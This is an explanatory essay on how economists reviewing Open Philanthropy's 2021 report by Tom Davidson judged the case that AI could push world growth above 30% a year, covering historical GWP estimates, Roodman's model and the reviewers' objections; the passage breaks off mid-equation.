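# Economists' objections to Open Philanthropy's report on AI and explosive economic growth

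## The report's argument and the economists who reviewed it

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a long report by staff researcher Tom Davidson. The report asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could push world economic growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, before 2100. Davidson judged this plausible and gave it a probability of at least 10%. Open Philanthropy had asked economists and a few other researchers to criticise drafts, and it put eight of their reviews online, some with Davidson's replies. The reviewers disagreed with Davidson, and with one another, about how an economy speeds up, what could hold it back, and whether the usual measure of output would show the change at all.

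*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) came out of Open Philanthropy's work on the risks of AI. Davidson explains that a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to about 20 to 30% a year, and had put the chance of it by 2100 at about 80%. Cotra's estimate would have to be wrong if economics gave strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, so Davidson set out to learn whether it does. Showing that it does not takes less evidence than supporting a forecast. A reviewer who finds 30% growth merely improbable has not shown that economics rules it out, but may still have good reason to think Davidson's probability too high.

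### Output, inputs and returns

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Final goods and services are those that people consume, such as a meal or a haircut, or invest in, such as a new server farm. GWP also equals the world's population times average income, so it can double if population doubles, if average income doubles, or if both grow by smaller amounts.

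Davidson calls growth of GWP above 30% a year "explosive". At exactly 30%, the economy doubles about every 2.6 years, against about 23 years at 3%. Output grows nearly fourteenfold in ten years at 30%, which would take about 89 years at 3%. Davidson illustrates this pace with electrification in a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to move their factories and homes to electricity, and at ten times the speed they would have needed seven years. The probabilities Davidson assigned are for growth that stays above 30% for more than ten years.

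To explain where output comes from, economists combine a few inputs in an equation. Capital (K) is the stock of durable things that help to produce output, such as machines, computers and buildings. Labour (L) is human work. Technology (A) is the stock of ideas about how to turn the other two into something useful. A common form of the equation is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output and α, often set near one third, says how much capital matters relative to labour. Productivity is output per unit of inputs, and it is a different thing from output: a country whose people use better technology to work half as many hours can become more productive without producing more.

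Some inputs are accumulable, meaning their quantity rises when output rises. Capital is the clearest example, since societies use part of each year's output to build more machines. Technology is also accumulable if a richer society pays for more research. Labour was accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children, but it is not in rich countries today.

If a firm builds a second factory with the same machines and number of workers as its first, its output doubles. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If the firm's engineers also improve the design so that each factory makes twice as much, output quadruples, though machines, workers and technology have each only doubled. These are increasing returns, and they arise because each new factory needs its own machines and workers, but any number of factories can use the same idea without depleting it.

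If the firm can buy more machines but cannot find more workers, its output rises much less. With α at one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, and raising it another 26% requires doubling them again. In Davidson's example, a billion good laptops given to the workers who need them most would noticeably raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing because there would be too few people to use them.

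Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns to the inputs that can accumulate. *Comments on GWP Growth*, by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, one of the reviewers, explains this rule more clearly than the draft report did. With decreasing returns, growth gradually stops unless something outside the system, such as a rising population, sustains it. With constant returns and no outside source of growth, the economy grows at a steady percentage rate. With increasing returns, the percentage rate itself rises over time, which economists call super-exponential growth. Technology is hard to fit into this test because nobody can simply buy a second unit of it. If each improvement takes more research than the last, doubling technology takes more than double the research effort, and any calculation of returns has to account for that extra effort.

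### From more people to more machines

Davidson's main argument has three steps, starting with the historical record. In the estimates used by David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, the growth rate of GWP first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Another would bring the rate to 30%. Davidson did not base his forecast on this pattern alone. The figures for early centuries are very uncertain, and since about 1900 income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year, without speeding up. Someone who looked only at the last 150 years would expect that steady growth to continue, unlike someone who looked at the last ten thousand.

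The second step is meant to explain both patterns. In a simple example, every hundred new ideas, such as better farming methods or customs that prevent disease, let the population double. A small population might need three thousand years to think of the first hundred. After doubling, it might find the next hundred in a thousand years, and after doubling again, the hundred after that in three hundred. Several well-known models of long-run growth contain a loop like this, in which more ideas lead to more people, who have more ideas. Davidson cites as evidence a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the loop would predict, though five regions is a small sample.

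The loop broke in the richer countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier (the demographic transition). New ideas then made people richer without increasing the population. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as this account implies it should have.

The number of researchers kept rising throughout the twentieth century, but economic growth did not speed up. Davidson argues that ideas have been getting harder to find, so an ever larger research workforce has been just enough to keep growth at about 2%. Models built on this balance are called semi-endogenous growth models. Davidson accepts their implication that as population growth slows, the research workforce will grow more slowly too, and economic growth should fade. The report treats both stagnation and explosive growth as real possibilities for this century.

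AI enters at the third step. If machines could do the work of researchers and everyone else, people could use the proceeds of growth to build more workers, so more output would in effect lead to more labour again. New ideas would lead to better software, better computers and more wealth to spend on both. That would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. In the equation, machines take the place of L as well as K, so output depends only on technology and machines: Y = A × K.

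Suppose that machines can operate without workers, that every $100 of machines yields $25 of output a year, and that society invests a fifth of its output in new machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year. Doubling the number of machines doubles both output and investment, so the growth rate stays at 5%. If machines still needed workers, the growth rate would fall because there would be too few workers to run the extra machines. If the level of technology doubles instead, the same $100 of machines yields $50, and the stock grows by 10% a year. Growth therefore rises as technology improves, and the growing stock of machines also does the research that improves technology. In the models that Davidson examined, growth could still take a few decades to reach 30% a year, because machines must first become numerous enough to outweigh the human workforce.

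Davidson concludes that for explosive growth, AI would have to speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in producing goods, doing research, and putting new technology to use. These include starting companies, doing frontier science, and running and upgrading factories. If some essential task still needs people, the supply of people may continue to limit growth. To test the models, Davidson used a deliberately simple case, the "AI robot", which replaces one human worker and costs less. Nobody disputes that such robots would be a drastic change. The reviewers question how far real AI might fall short of this case, and what would follow even if it didn't.

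Two further arguments support the main one. One is that economists have built many models purely to account for growth since 1900, and a good number of these also produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers. The other, which doesn't rely on a model, is that growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons nobody understands well, so it would be odd to feel sure that it will never do so again. The three arguments can fail separately. Rejecting the population estimates for 5000 BCE weakens the main argument but doesn't affect the one based on growth since 1900. Someone who distrusts all growth models is left with the third argument, which supports only keeping an open mind about explosive growth.

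### The reviewers and how they worked

The most recent survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson could find was evidence against his view. Every expert in it thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. But the survey is limited evidence, because its organisers showed the experts growth figures for the twentieth century only and did not mention AI, and the experts rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10. The reviews are a better guide to professional opinion because the reviewers had read Davidson's argument.

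An appendix in Open Philanthropy's archived copy of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* lists eight reviewers who agreed to have their reviews published. Four of them reviewed the final version: Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University; Dietrich Vollrath, who studies economic growth at the University of Houston; Paul Gaggl, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte; and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Open Philanthropy recruited Jones to review the report, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI and then founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). The other four reviewed earlier drafts: Korinek, the growth theorist Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics, the economist Philip Trammell,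 and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI.

Ben Jones is easily confused with Charles "Chad" Jones of Stanford University, who developed several of the growth models Davidson relies on. Chad Jones also commented on the report, and Davidson thanks both men in the acknowledgements, but of the two only Ben Jones has a published review. They wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion, and Ben Jones cites it in his review for its technical arguments.

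The reviews took different forms. Vollrath filled in a questionnaire covering general impressions, missing considerations, whether the reasons for expecting explosive growth were good ones, and "knife-edge" conditions, meaning assumptions that must hold exactly for a model to give steady growth. It also included a question about the probability of explosive growth if AI can replace humans in every task. Korinek answered an earlier set of questions, including whether Davidson should publish the report at all, and thought it would be a useful contribution, given some additions and qualifications. Gaggl sent a letter instead of filling in the form, after spending about seven hours with the material. Ben Jones wrote a short essay and then exchanged replies with Davidson, with each writing twice in total. Davidson and Vollrath continued their discussion by email, mostly about whether people would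 want so much more output, and Davidson later sorted the messages by topic for publication.

Davidson revised the report in response to some of the criticism, so some published objections no longer apply to it. The clearest case is Korinek's review, to which Davidson added notes on the later changes. The draft had focused on whether labour was growing. Korinek proposed asking whether there were increasing returns to all the inputs that can accumulate, and Davidson rewrote the argument in those terms. Davidson also clarified the difference between models that explain the source of growth and models that take it as given, and added a warning that every existing growth model may leave out something important.

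The reviews of the final version also led to changes. Vollrath complained that the report seemed to treat ever-faster growth as the default and leave sceptics to argue against it. Davidson replied that he had meant to present two rival patterns side by side, suspected that the abstract was to blame, and edited it. The published abstract mentions the 150 years of steady growth before it turns to the acceleration over ten thousand years. Vollrath's complaint about framing has therefore lost some of its force, but his objections about demand and output still stand because rewording could not answer them.

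### Where the reviewers came down

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Ben Jones praised the report as balanced and clear but wrote that reaching 30% growth "strikes me as very unlikely". He declined to give a probability. By the end of the exchange he had softened slightly, allowing that about a decade of such growth was more plausible than a sustained run. That is close to the minimum length Davidson had in mind when assigning probabilities, so part of their disagreement was about how long the growth would last.

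Even assuming AI that can do everything people do, Vollrath put the probability of explosive growth in GWP at about zero and of explosive growth in productivity at "probably like 20%". The figures differ because he thought people would use much of the gain in productivity to work less and to buy things that are slow to make. His near-zero estimate is more radical than Jones's "very unlikely" because it takes such AI as given, while Jones's judgment may include a good deal of doubt about whether it will ever exist.

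Gaggl was the most sympathetic of the four economists whose verdicts appear below. He agreed that AI might bring explosive growth and could imagine it lasting a few decades, but he doubted that people could keep increasing their consumption for much longer than that. Korinek wanted to put some weight on steady growth continuing, some on the older acceleration resuming, and "significant weight" on neither pattern holding. He also thought that AI could advance enormously while GWP, which counts only what humans consume and invest in, barely moved.

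In an online comment after publication, Davidson acknowledged that two of the reviewers, including Jones, gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than the report does, but he objected that a critic had made the reviews sound more hostile than they were. He has a point about their tone, since Jones and Korinek both praised the report generously. But they praised its clarity and the questions it raised, and Jones still thought explosive growth was much less likely than the report's estimate.

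The verdicts cannot be averaged, because the reviewers were not all judging the same event.

| Reviewer | Version read | Verdict on explosive growth | What the verdict assumes or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Jones | Final | "Very unlikely"; no number | Growth of 30% by 2100; about a decade of it is more plausible than a sustained run |
| Vollrath | Final | Near 0% for GWP; near 20% for productivity | AI that can replace people in every task |
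| Gaggl | Final | Conceivable for a few decades; no number | AI does all production, and people stay in charge and own the output |
| Korinek | Earlier draft | Significant weight on no past pattern holding; no number | AI could take off while GWP stagnates |

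## What the historical growth record can and cannot show

Davidson's argument from history makes three claims: world growth is far faster now than it was for most of human history, it sped up gradually over thousands of years, and its past tenfold rise is a precedent for another, to 30% a year. Ben Jones accepts that growth accelerated, takes no position on how gradual the change was, and rejects the precedent. These positions are consistent because the evidence is much stronger for some of the claims than for others.

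### That growth accelerated

Nobody measured national income in 1500, but Jones uses an argument from the economist Lant Pritchett's 1997 paper "Divergence, Big Time" to infer that growth was once slower than modern rates. People who cannot get enough food die, so average income cannot stay below a certain floor. If incomes had always grown at modern rates, people only a few generations before 1870 would have been below that floor.

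Jones puts US income per person today at about 100 times the floor, the least a person needs to stay alive. Income grew roughly 14-fold between 1870 and 2016, according to the Open Philanthropy report, so in 1870 it was about seven times the floor. Growth since then has averaged about 1.8% a year, and at that rate income takes some 110 years to grow sevenfold. If it had grown that fast before 1870 too, Americans would have been at the edge of starvation in about 1760, and in 1500 they would have been living on a hundredth of the floor.

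France gives a similar result in dollars. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put French income per head at $3,086 in 1870 and $38,911 in 2019, against a subsistence level of $658 (all in 2011 prices). Income therefore grew by 1.7% a year. Projected backwards at that rate, it reaches subsistence in about 1779 and falls below $6 a year by 1500. The subsistence level is a rough figure, but halving it moves the 1779 date back by only about 40 years.

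The same reasoning puts an upper limit on earlier income growth without using any ancient data. If French incomes in year 1 were at least at subsistence level, they rose at most 4.7-fold by 1870. That is an average of at most about 0.08% a year, roughly a twentieth of the modern rate.

Explosive growth, however, refers to growth in gross world product (GWP), which can rise through population growth alone. GWP has grown at about 2.8% a year since 1870, but its average growth before then must have been slower. If it had always grown at 2.8%, GWP in the early twelfth century would have been only enough to feed two people.

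So growth did accelerate, and the poor quality of early statistics is no reason to doubt it. But the argument only compares the period since 1870 with all the time before it, so it doesn't show how growth changed from the earlier rate to the later one.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Roodman estimated GWP by multiplying world population by average income. His population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from a historical atlas published in 1978. Historians estimate such figures from ancient censuses, where any exist, and from how many people a given kind of farming could support. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

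Income estimates rest on even less evidence. Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 per person, in 1990 prices, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500 he used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, with some later revisions. He filled the gaps by assuming that income moved in step with population. For example, world population grew from 265 million in 1000 to 438 million in 1500, and 61% of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, had happened by 1200. Roodman therefore moved income 61% of the way from $453 to $625 on the same scale, which gives $551 for 1200.

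This rule can give wrong results. Historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income falls between 1300 and 1400 because population fell. An earlier series by the economist Bradford De Long used a different method, and the two disagree even about whether income rose or fell. Maddison's figures show average income falling slightly between years 1 and 1000, while De Long's method shows it rising by more than a fifth.

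For most of the period, GWP is nearly proportional to population. Between 10,000 BCE and year 1, population in Roodman's series grew 42-fold, while income per person grew by only 17%. To indicate the likely errors, he borrowed ranges from a database built for climate research. The ranges are 1% either way for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. The database's compilers did not say how likely the true figures are to fall inside them.

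### A smooth climb or one slow step

On the smooth account, which Davidson favours, the feedback loop between people and ideas gradually raised the growth rate over thousands of years. On the rival account, the economy grew at a slow and roughly steady rate until about 1500, then went through a single transition to a faster steady rate, which it reached in about 1900. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, has proposed a version of this rival account. Davidson acknowledges in the Open Philanthropy report that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise such a transition around the Industrial Revolution. In one of them, a shortage of land holds output back until technology is good enough for firms to profit from methods that need less land.

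The table below gives the average growth rates in Roodman's series, and the number of times that GWP doubled in each period.

| Period | GWP growth per year | Doublings of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.3 |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.04% | 0.5 |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 0.07% | 3.0 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 1.8 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.6 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 1.2 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.5 |
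| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| 1870–1950 | 2.0% | 2.2 |
| 1950–2019 | 3.9% | 3.8 |

Growth has clearly sped up overall, but it was slower in the first millennium CE than between 4000 and 1000 BCE. The world population figures for that earlier period are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, roughly doubling every thousand years. They look more like the result of a rule of thumb than four separate estimates.

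Davidson says growth first passed 0.3% in about 1400, which makes the climb seem steadier than it was. In the series Roodman published, growth already passes 0.3% in the eleventh century, is zero in the thirteenth, passes 0.3% again in the fifteenth, and drops to about 0.1% in the seventeenth.

The error range for GWP in year 1 is wide enough that growth before 1500 could have sped up, slowed down or stayed about the same. Taken at face value, the estimates show GWP growing by about 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to year 1 and by 0.08% from then until 1500, which is almost no change. If true GWP in year 1 was 75% lower than the estimate, growth roughly quadrupled between the two periods, from 0.045% to 0.18%. If it was 75% higher, growth nearly halved. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

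Roodman has made the most careful attempt to find a pattern in these figures. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is GWP, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, size makes no difference and the economy grows at a steady percentage rate. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman described the pattern in plainer words for Open Philanthropy: on average, the world economy has doubled faster the bigger it has become.

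Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46% (2^0.55 is 1.46), so the growth rate rises tenfold after about six doublings. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's predicted range, and a version with steady growth fits far worse. The equation reaches infinite output in about 2047 if projected forward, but its fit to past data does not settle whether it should be used that way.

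To test whether bad ancient data could have produced this result, Roodman shrank every figure in line with its uncertainty, which lowered B to 0.49, and then inflated every figure, which raised it to 0.62. Switching to De Long's series, with both series ending in 2000, lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52. All of these values are well above zero. But the first two tests shift all the ancient figures in the same direction, so they do not cover a case in which the figure for year 1 is wrong and its neighbours are right. A positive B also does not favour the smooth account, because any history that starts with almost no growth and ends at 3% will produce one, whether growth rose gradually or jumped.

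The places where Roodman's model fits badly are more useful. GWP sits higher and higher in the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then lower and lower from 1960. Random errors would very rarely come in runs like this (p = 0.007). A step change in growth would produce this pattern, because growth would be faster than the model predicts during the transition and slower afterwards. The smooth account can explain the later shortfall, because falling birth rates broke the loop between output and population. The earlier burst is harder to explain, and Davidson concedes that there were important structural changes around the Industrial Revolution.

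Income per head looks even more like a step. When Roodman fitted the same equation to it, the typical simulated history took off by 6600 BCE, more than eight thousand years too early. He considers the equation less suitable for income per head because societies reinvest their output, not their average income. This result therefore should not count for much on its own.

The model also works poorly with data from before 10,000 BCE. When Roodman ran it from a million years ago, it implied a 98% chance that humanity's growth would never take off. One of his explanations is that language changed how technology develops by letting people share ideas much faster, and he prefers to use only data from after that change. That is sensible, but if the rules of growth changed once, it is easier to believe that they changed again around 1700.

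For the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson went further by removing early data, refitting Roodman's model to series that began in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Explosive growth by 2100 was still more likely than not under the model when the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not when they began in 1600 or later, because the slowdown since 1950 then had more influence on the fit.

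This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the forecast depends on guesses about the Bronze Age, but it does not show that growth rose smoothly. A series from 1300 to the present contains the whole of the supposed step, and the model would forecast further acceleration whether growth had risen smoothly or in a step. The result disappears when the series starts in 1600, by which time, on the step account, the transition had already begun.

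Michael Kremer compared five isolated regions using only rankings of their early population and later technology, so his comparison doesn't require ancient growth rates. The regions were Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, and all of them had only hunter-gatherers 10,000 years ago. The two rankings match exactly. Five regions can be ranked in 120 different orders, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the match.

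But ranking the regions by land area gives the same order, and a larger land mass is likely to have more species worth domesticating. Davidson notes in the Open Philanthropy report that Eurasia's better supply of suitable plants and animals might be enough to explain why Australia took up farming later. He lists a proper assessment of Kremer's result as work still to do. Even if Kremer was right that more people produce more ideas, growth need not have risen smoothly, since a larger population could also bring a sudden takeoff sooner.

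Roodman re-examined another part of Kremer's paper, which used world population figures to estimate B, a measure of how strongly growth depends on size. Kremer's estimate was 1.03. Roodman used a method that treats random shocks more consistently, and data up to 2019, which include the worldwide fall in fertility. He estimated B at 0.56, so the effect remains but is about half as strong.

Davidson and Garfinkel both examined whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, and they disagree. Garfinkel also argues that new ideas were not the main driver of growth in that period. Davidson still gives more weight to the account in which growth accelerated smoothly. He may be right, but his best reason is that the mechanism is plausible, and the figures for the years before 1500 fit either account.

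### Whether a tenfold rise has a precedent

Suppose that growth did accelerate, by whichever route. It is a further question what this implies about the future, and here Jones disagrees with Davidson. His objection runs as follows:

1. The supposed precedent is that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could rise tenfold again.
2. The figure of ten depends on the starting rate, and at various times in the past growth was 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.03% or nothing at all.
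3. If a tenfold rise counts as a precedent, the larger ratios should count too. They would make growth of 300% a year, or even infinite growth, seem possible.
4. Measured in percentage points, the rise is about 3 whatever the starting rate.
5. History therefore shows that growth can rise by about 3 points. It contains nothing like the 27-point rise that would take growth to 30%.

| Past growth rate | Ratio to 3% | Next rate if the ratio repeats | Rise in points | Next rate if the rise repeats |
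|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 | about 6% |
| 0% | infinite | no limit | 3 | 6% |

The arithmetic is correct. In his reply to Jones, Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient growth rate and said this made him less inclined to rely on the argument. The last step is the weak point, because the rise in percentage points isn't a better guide to how growth could change next just because it is easy to measure reliably.

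Davidson illustrated this by imagining two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, and so does not rule out another tenfold rise. The other replies that the ratio is unreliable, that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years. The second economist reasons as Jones does and turns out to be wrong.

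The example shows that measuring changes in growth in percentage points can fail badly. It is weaker evidence that ratios work, because Davidson chose a date not long before the prediction came true. An economist in year 1 could have noted that growth had risen more than twentyfold since the first farmers and refused to rule out another tenfold rise. That rise did not come for more than 1,800 years, and growth slowed first. However, Davidson told Jones that the argument is "far from" proving that 30% growth is possible, and offered it as an answer to people who dismiss the idea because it sounds crazy.

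Timing is also a difficulty. Davidson accepts in the Open Philanthropy report that reaching 30% growth by 2100 would require a faster tenfold rise in the growth rate than any in the past. He replies that each such rise has taken much less time than the one before, but the record has only two to compare, and their dates come from the same uncertain series.

His other defence against Jones is to require a starting rate that human societies sustained while GWP doubled several times in a row. This rules out zero, since an economy that doesn't grow never doubles, and so avoids the infinite ratio.

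Davidson's rule does not lead to a ratio of ten, though. Between the start of farming and modern times, the only growth rate in Roodman's series that lasted for about three doublings is the 0.07% a year from 4000 to 1000 BCE. Growth has risen more than fortyfold since then, and another such rise would take it from 3% to well over 100% a year. The case for starting at 0.3%, which would give a ratio of ten, is weaker. Growth averaged 0.32% from 1400 to 1820, but GWP doubled slightly less than twice in that time, and the rate varied between about 0.1% and 0.5%. GWP also doubled five times among hunter-gatherers between 1 million and 10,000 BCE, at about 0.00035% a year. If that period counts, the ratio to modern growth is more than 8,000. Davidson's rule makes the ratio finite, but Jones's complaint that it could be almost anything still applies.

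The rule also conflicts with the smooth account. If every doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by 46%, no rate can last for several doublings. Long-lasting rates fit the step account, but that account has only two examples since the first farmers, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson looked for a pattern in past steps and tentatively predicted another by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or less. Davidson thinks there are too few steps to support such a forecast, but he adds, fairly, that anyone who believes in steps needs a reason to think there will be no more.

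Whether to measure changes in growth as ratios or in percentage points depends on what makes economies grow. In Roodman's equation, each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so ratios are the natural measure. Davidson used ratios for this reason in his own forecasting model, and notes in the Open Philanthropy report that they lead to forecasts of explosive growth much sooner than percentage points would. But the equation makes sense only if higher output leads to more workers, as it did before birth rates fell. Unless something restores that link, there is no particular reason to expect the next change in growth to be by the same ratio as the last. AI that could replace people might restore it, but then the case for 30% growth would depend on what such AI could do, and the past tenfold rise would add little to it.

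## Whether growth models fitted to the past can be projected forward

Even perfect records of world output since 10,000 BCE would not be enough to predict how fast the economy will grow this century, because the past pattern of growth might not continue. Korinek doubted that anyone understands growth well enough to project either the steady growth since about 1900 or the acceleration before it forward. Vollrath had more faith in the standard theory of modern growth, and thought that anyone who forecasts a departure from it has to justify the forecast.

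### Why growth equations may stop working

A growth equation summarises the combined result of what billions of people do. Korinek argues that because economists do not fully understand how this activity produces the pattern the equation describes, they cannot say why the equation has held or when it will stop holding. He is unsure whether the roughly exponential growth of the past two centuries has a deeper cause or is a coincidence.

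His example is the size of living things. For billions of years every organism was a single cell, and sizes hardly changed. Sizes then increased suddenly with multicellular life, and by the time of the dinosaurs the maximum size seemed to be growing ever faster. Someone who extended that curve would expect organisms to be infinitely large by now, or at least tall enough to reach the Moon.

The example also counts against forecasts of steady growth. An observer who had watched single cells for billions of years and expected more of the same would not have foreseen the dinosaurs. Everyone in this debate agrees that economic growth has a limit, but the example doesn't show where it lies. The economist Robert Solow once complained about models in which output passes every bound "before Christmas", and some of the models behind the case for explosive growth do imply infinite output at a definite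 date. Davidson replies in the Open Philanthropy report that a theory can be useful within a limited range, as Newton's mechanics is at speeds well below that of light. He adds that in some models growth keeps rising without output ever becoming infinite. Korinek largely agrees, since he takes super-exponential growth seriously over periods that matter to humans, though not for ever. Forecasters disagree about whether the economy would reach its limits before or after growth passed 30% a year.

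Korinek also suggests that several unrelated processes may have produced the growth curve by chance. Estimates that Davidson cites in the Open Philanthropy report give this some support. John Fernald and Chad Jones attributed 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people who work in research, and another 20% to better education. Neither can rise indefinitely; the share of people in research, for example, cannot pass 100%. Population growth was also slowing, which should have reduced economic growth. If these estimates are roughly right, the steady 2% growth of the twentieth century came partly from temporary boosts that happened to offset slowing population growth, so its steadiness is a poor reason to expect it to continue.

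He prefers to explain faster growth after the Industrial Revolution by a structural break, a change in how the economy works that means relations fitted to earlier data no longer hold. Davidson also believes there was a break, but puts it around 1880, when rising output stopped leading to larger families. On either view, most of the ten-thousand-year record comes from an economy that worked differently from today's.

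Davidson built a model to correct a fault in Roodman's, and the forecast changed substantially. Roodman's equation implied growth of about 7% in 2020, more than twice the true rate, because it treated recent slow growth as a passing fluctuation. Davidson's model starts from the actual rate. Each time GWP grows by a set factor, the model multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from those in the historical record. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% per doubling of GWP. The median date for the start of explosive growth is 2043 in Roodman's model, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065, and 2082 in Davidson's, with a range of 2035 to 2870.

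Giving older data less weight also delays the forecast. In one version of the model, giving the figures for 1820 about half the weight of those for 2000 delays the median date by ten years. Giving them a quarter of the weight delays it by 46 years, and a twentieth by 190. Davidson calls the two heavier discounts unreasonable because they let the last fifty years dominate a forecast over a much longer period. But anyone who believes in a structural break has a good reason to discount the earlier figures that heavily. Davidson partly concedes this in a note to the Open Philanthropy report, where he says that unless AI can readily replace workers, even his preferred weights may give too much influence to times when more output meant more people.

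Davidson's main argument, however, does not depend on the curve continuing. He claims that growth would accelerate again if AI allowed labour to be accumulated like capital. Korinek broadly agreed, and added that if explosive growth requires a new structural break, equations fitted to the years before the break cannot predict when it will come. Roodman's projected date of 2043 is therefore not evidence about when such AI will arrive.

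The conditional claim still assumes that the relation between people and ideas would also hold between machines and ideas, and Korinek said that treating advanced AI as labour might be "tenuous". Davidson lowered his estimate of the probability that cheap robot workers would bring explosive growth, leaving unforeseen obstacles aside, from 90% to 80% because the models might fail in such a new situation. That is a small deduction, given that he accepts economists may be missing the main drivers of growth. Korinek gave no number, but the "significant weight" he put on no past pattern holding suggests a larger deduction.

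### Who has to make the case

Vollrath's objection concerns the starting assumption:

1. The view that growth will keep accelerating extends a historical pattern without a theory behind it.
2. Models of modern growth rest on plausible mechanisms, and it is very hard to get explosive growth out of them.
3. A forecast based on a mechanism deserves more trust than one that extends a curve.
4. Forecasters should therefore start from world growth of 1% to 4% a year, as seen since about 1850, and anyone who predicts 30% has to show why.

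He illustrated the third step with his daughter, whose weight tripled in her first year. If it had tripled every year, she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18. (A birth weight of 7 pounds, tripled 18 times, gives that figure.) She actually weighed barely over 100. Biologists' explanation of why children stop growing depends on hormone levels being just right, but it predicts adult weight far better than a curve fitted to infancy.

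Theory is clearly the better guide in this case, but growth economics is a much weaker theory than biology. Doctors have seen vast numbers of children grow up, so they could predict an adult's weight reasonably well even if they knew nothing about hormones. There is only one world economy, and nobody has seen one finish growing. Comparing countries does not solve this problem because countries share ideas. Chad Jones has pointed out that Belgium does not grow mainly through Belgian inventions. Davidson notes in the Open Philanthropy report that tests of growth theories against one another often give conflicting results.

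The arithmetic in the example also projects a constant growth rate, 200% a year for 18 years. That is the same kind of error as assuming that 2% growth will last because it has lasted so far. Vollrath acknowledged that nobody can dismiss explosive growth just because it has not happened yet, since a forecaster in 1750 would have predicted zero growth. He added that he also needed some justification to project growth of 1% to 4%.

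Many standard forecasts do just that. Davidson found that the statistical models economists use to project income to 2100 typically treat growth as

growth in a given year = long-run average + temporary deviation,

where the average never changes. Such a model cannot forecast lasting acceleration. Even if a forecaster fitted it to data in which growth was plainly speeding up, it would still give a constant long-run rate. Other forecasters project workers, machines and technology separately, but most of them assume that technology in the leading countries will improve at its recent pace. These are sensible methods if the economy keeps working as it did in the twentieth century, and they provide no evidence on whether it will.

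The first two steps of Vollrath's argument can also be challenged. Davidson offers a mechanism for the long acceleration, the loop between people and ideas, though the evidence for it is mixed. And standard models of modern growth produce explosive growth with one change, letting machines easily replace workers. Vollrath thought that using AI to do research was the best argument for explosive growth. He suggested that Davidson present the conditions under which such growth could occur and avoid seeming to say that it will.

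That is good advice, and it settles most of the dispute about the burden of proof. Anyone who says that economics rules out 30% growth has to show what is wrong with every model that allows it, while anyone who gives it a probability of 10% or more has to argue that the conditions in those models are likely enough to be met. Davidson tries to make this second argument, but the historical curve does little to support it.

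### Whether steady growth depends on a lucky number

Davidson had a theoretical reason for not treating steady growth as the default. In many models, the growth rate stays constant only if one number takes an exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. The growth rate keeps rising if that number is slightly higher and falls toward zero if it is slightly lower.

A model published by Marvin Frankel in 1962 is a simple case. Output is

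Y = A × K^α × (B × L)^(1−α), with B = (K/L)^γ,

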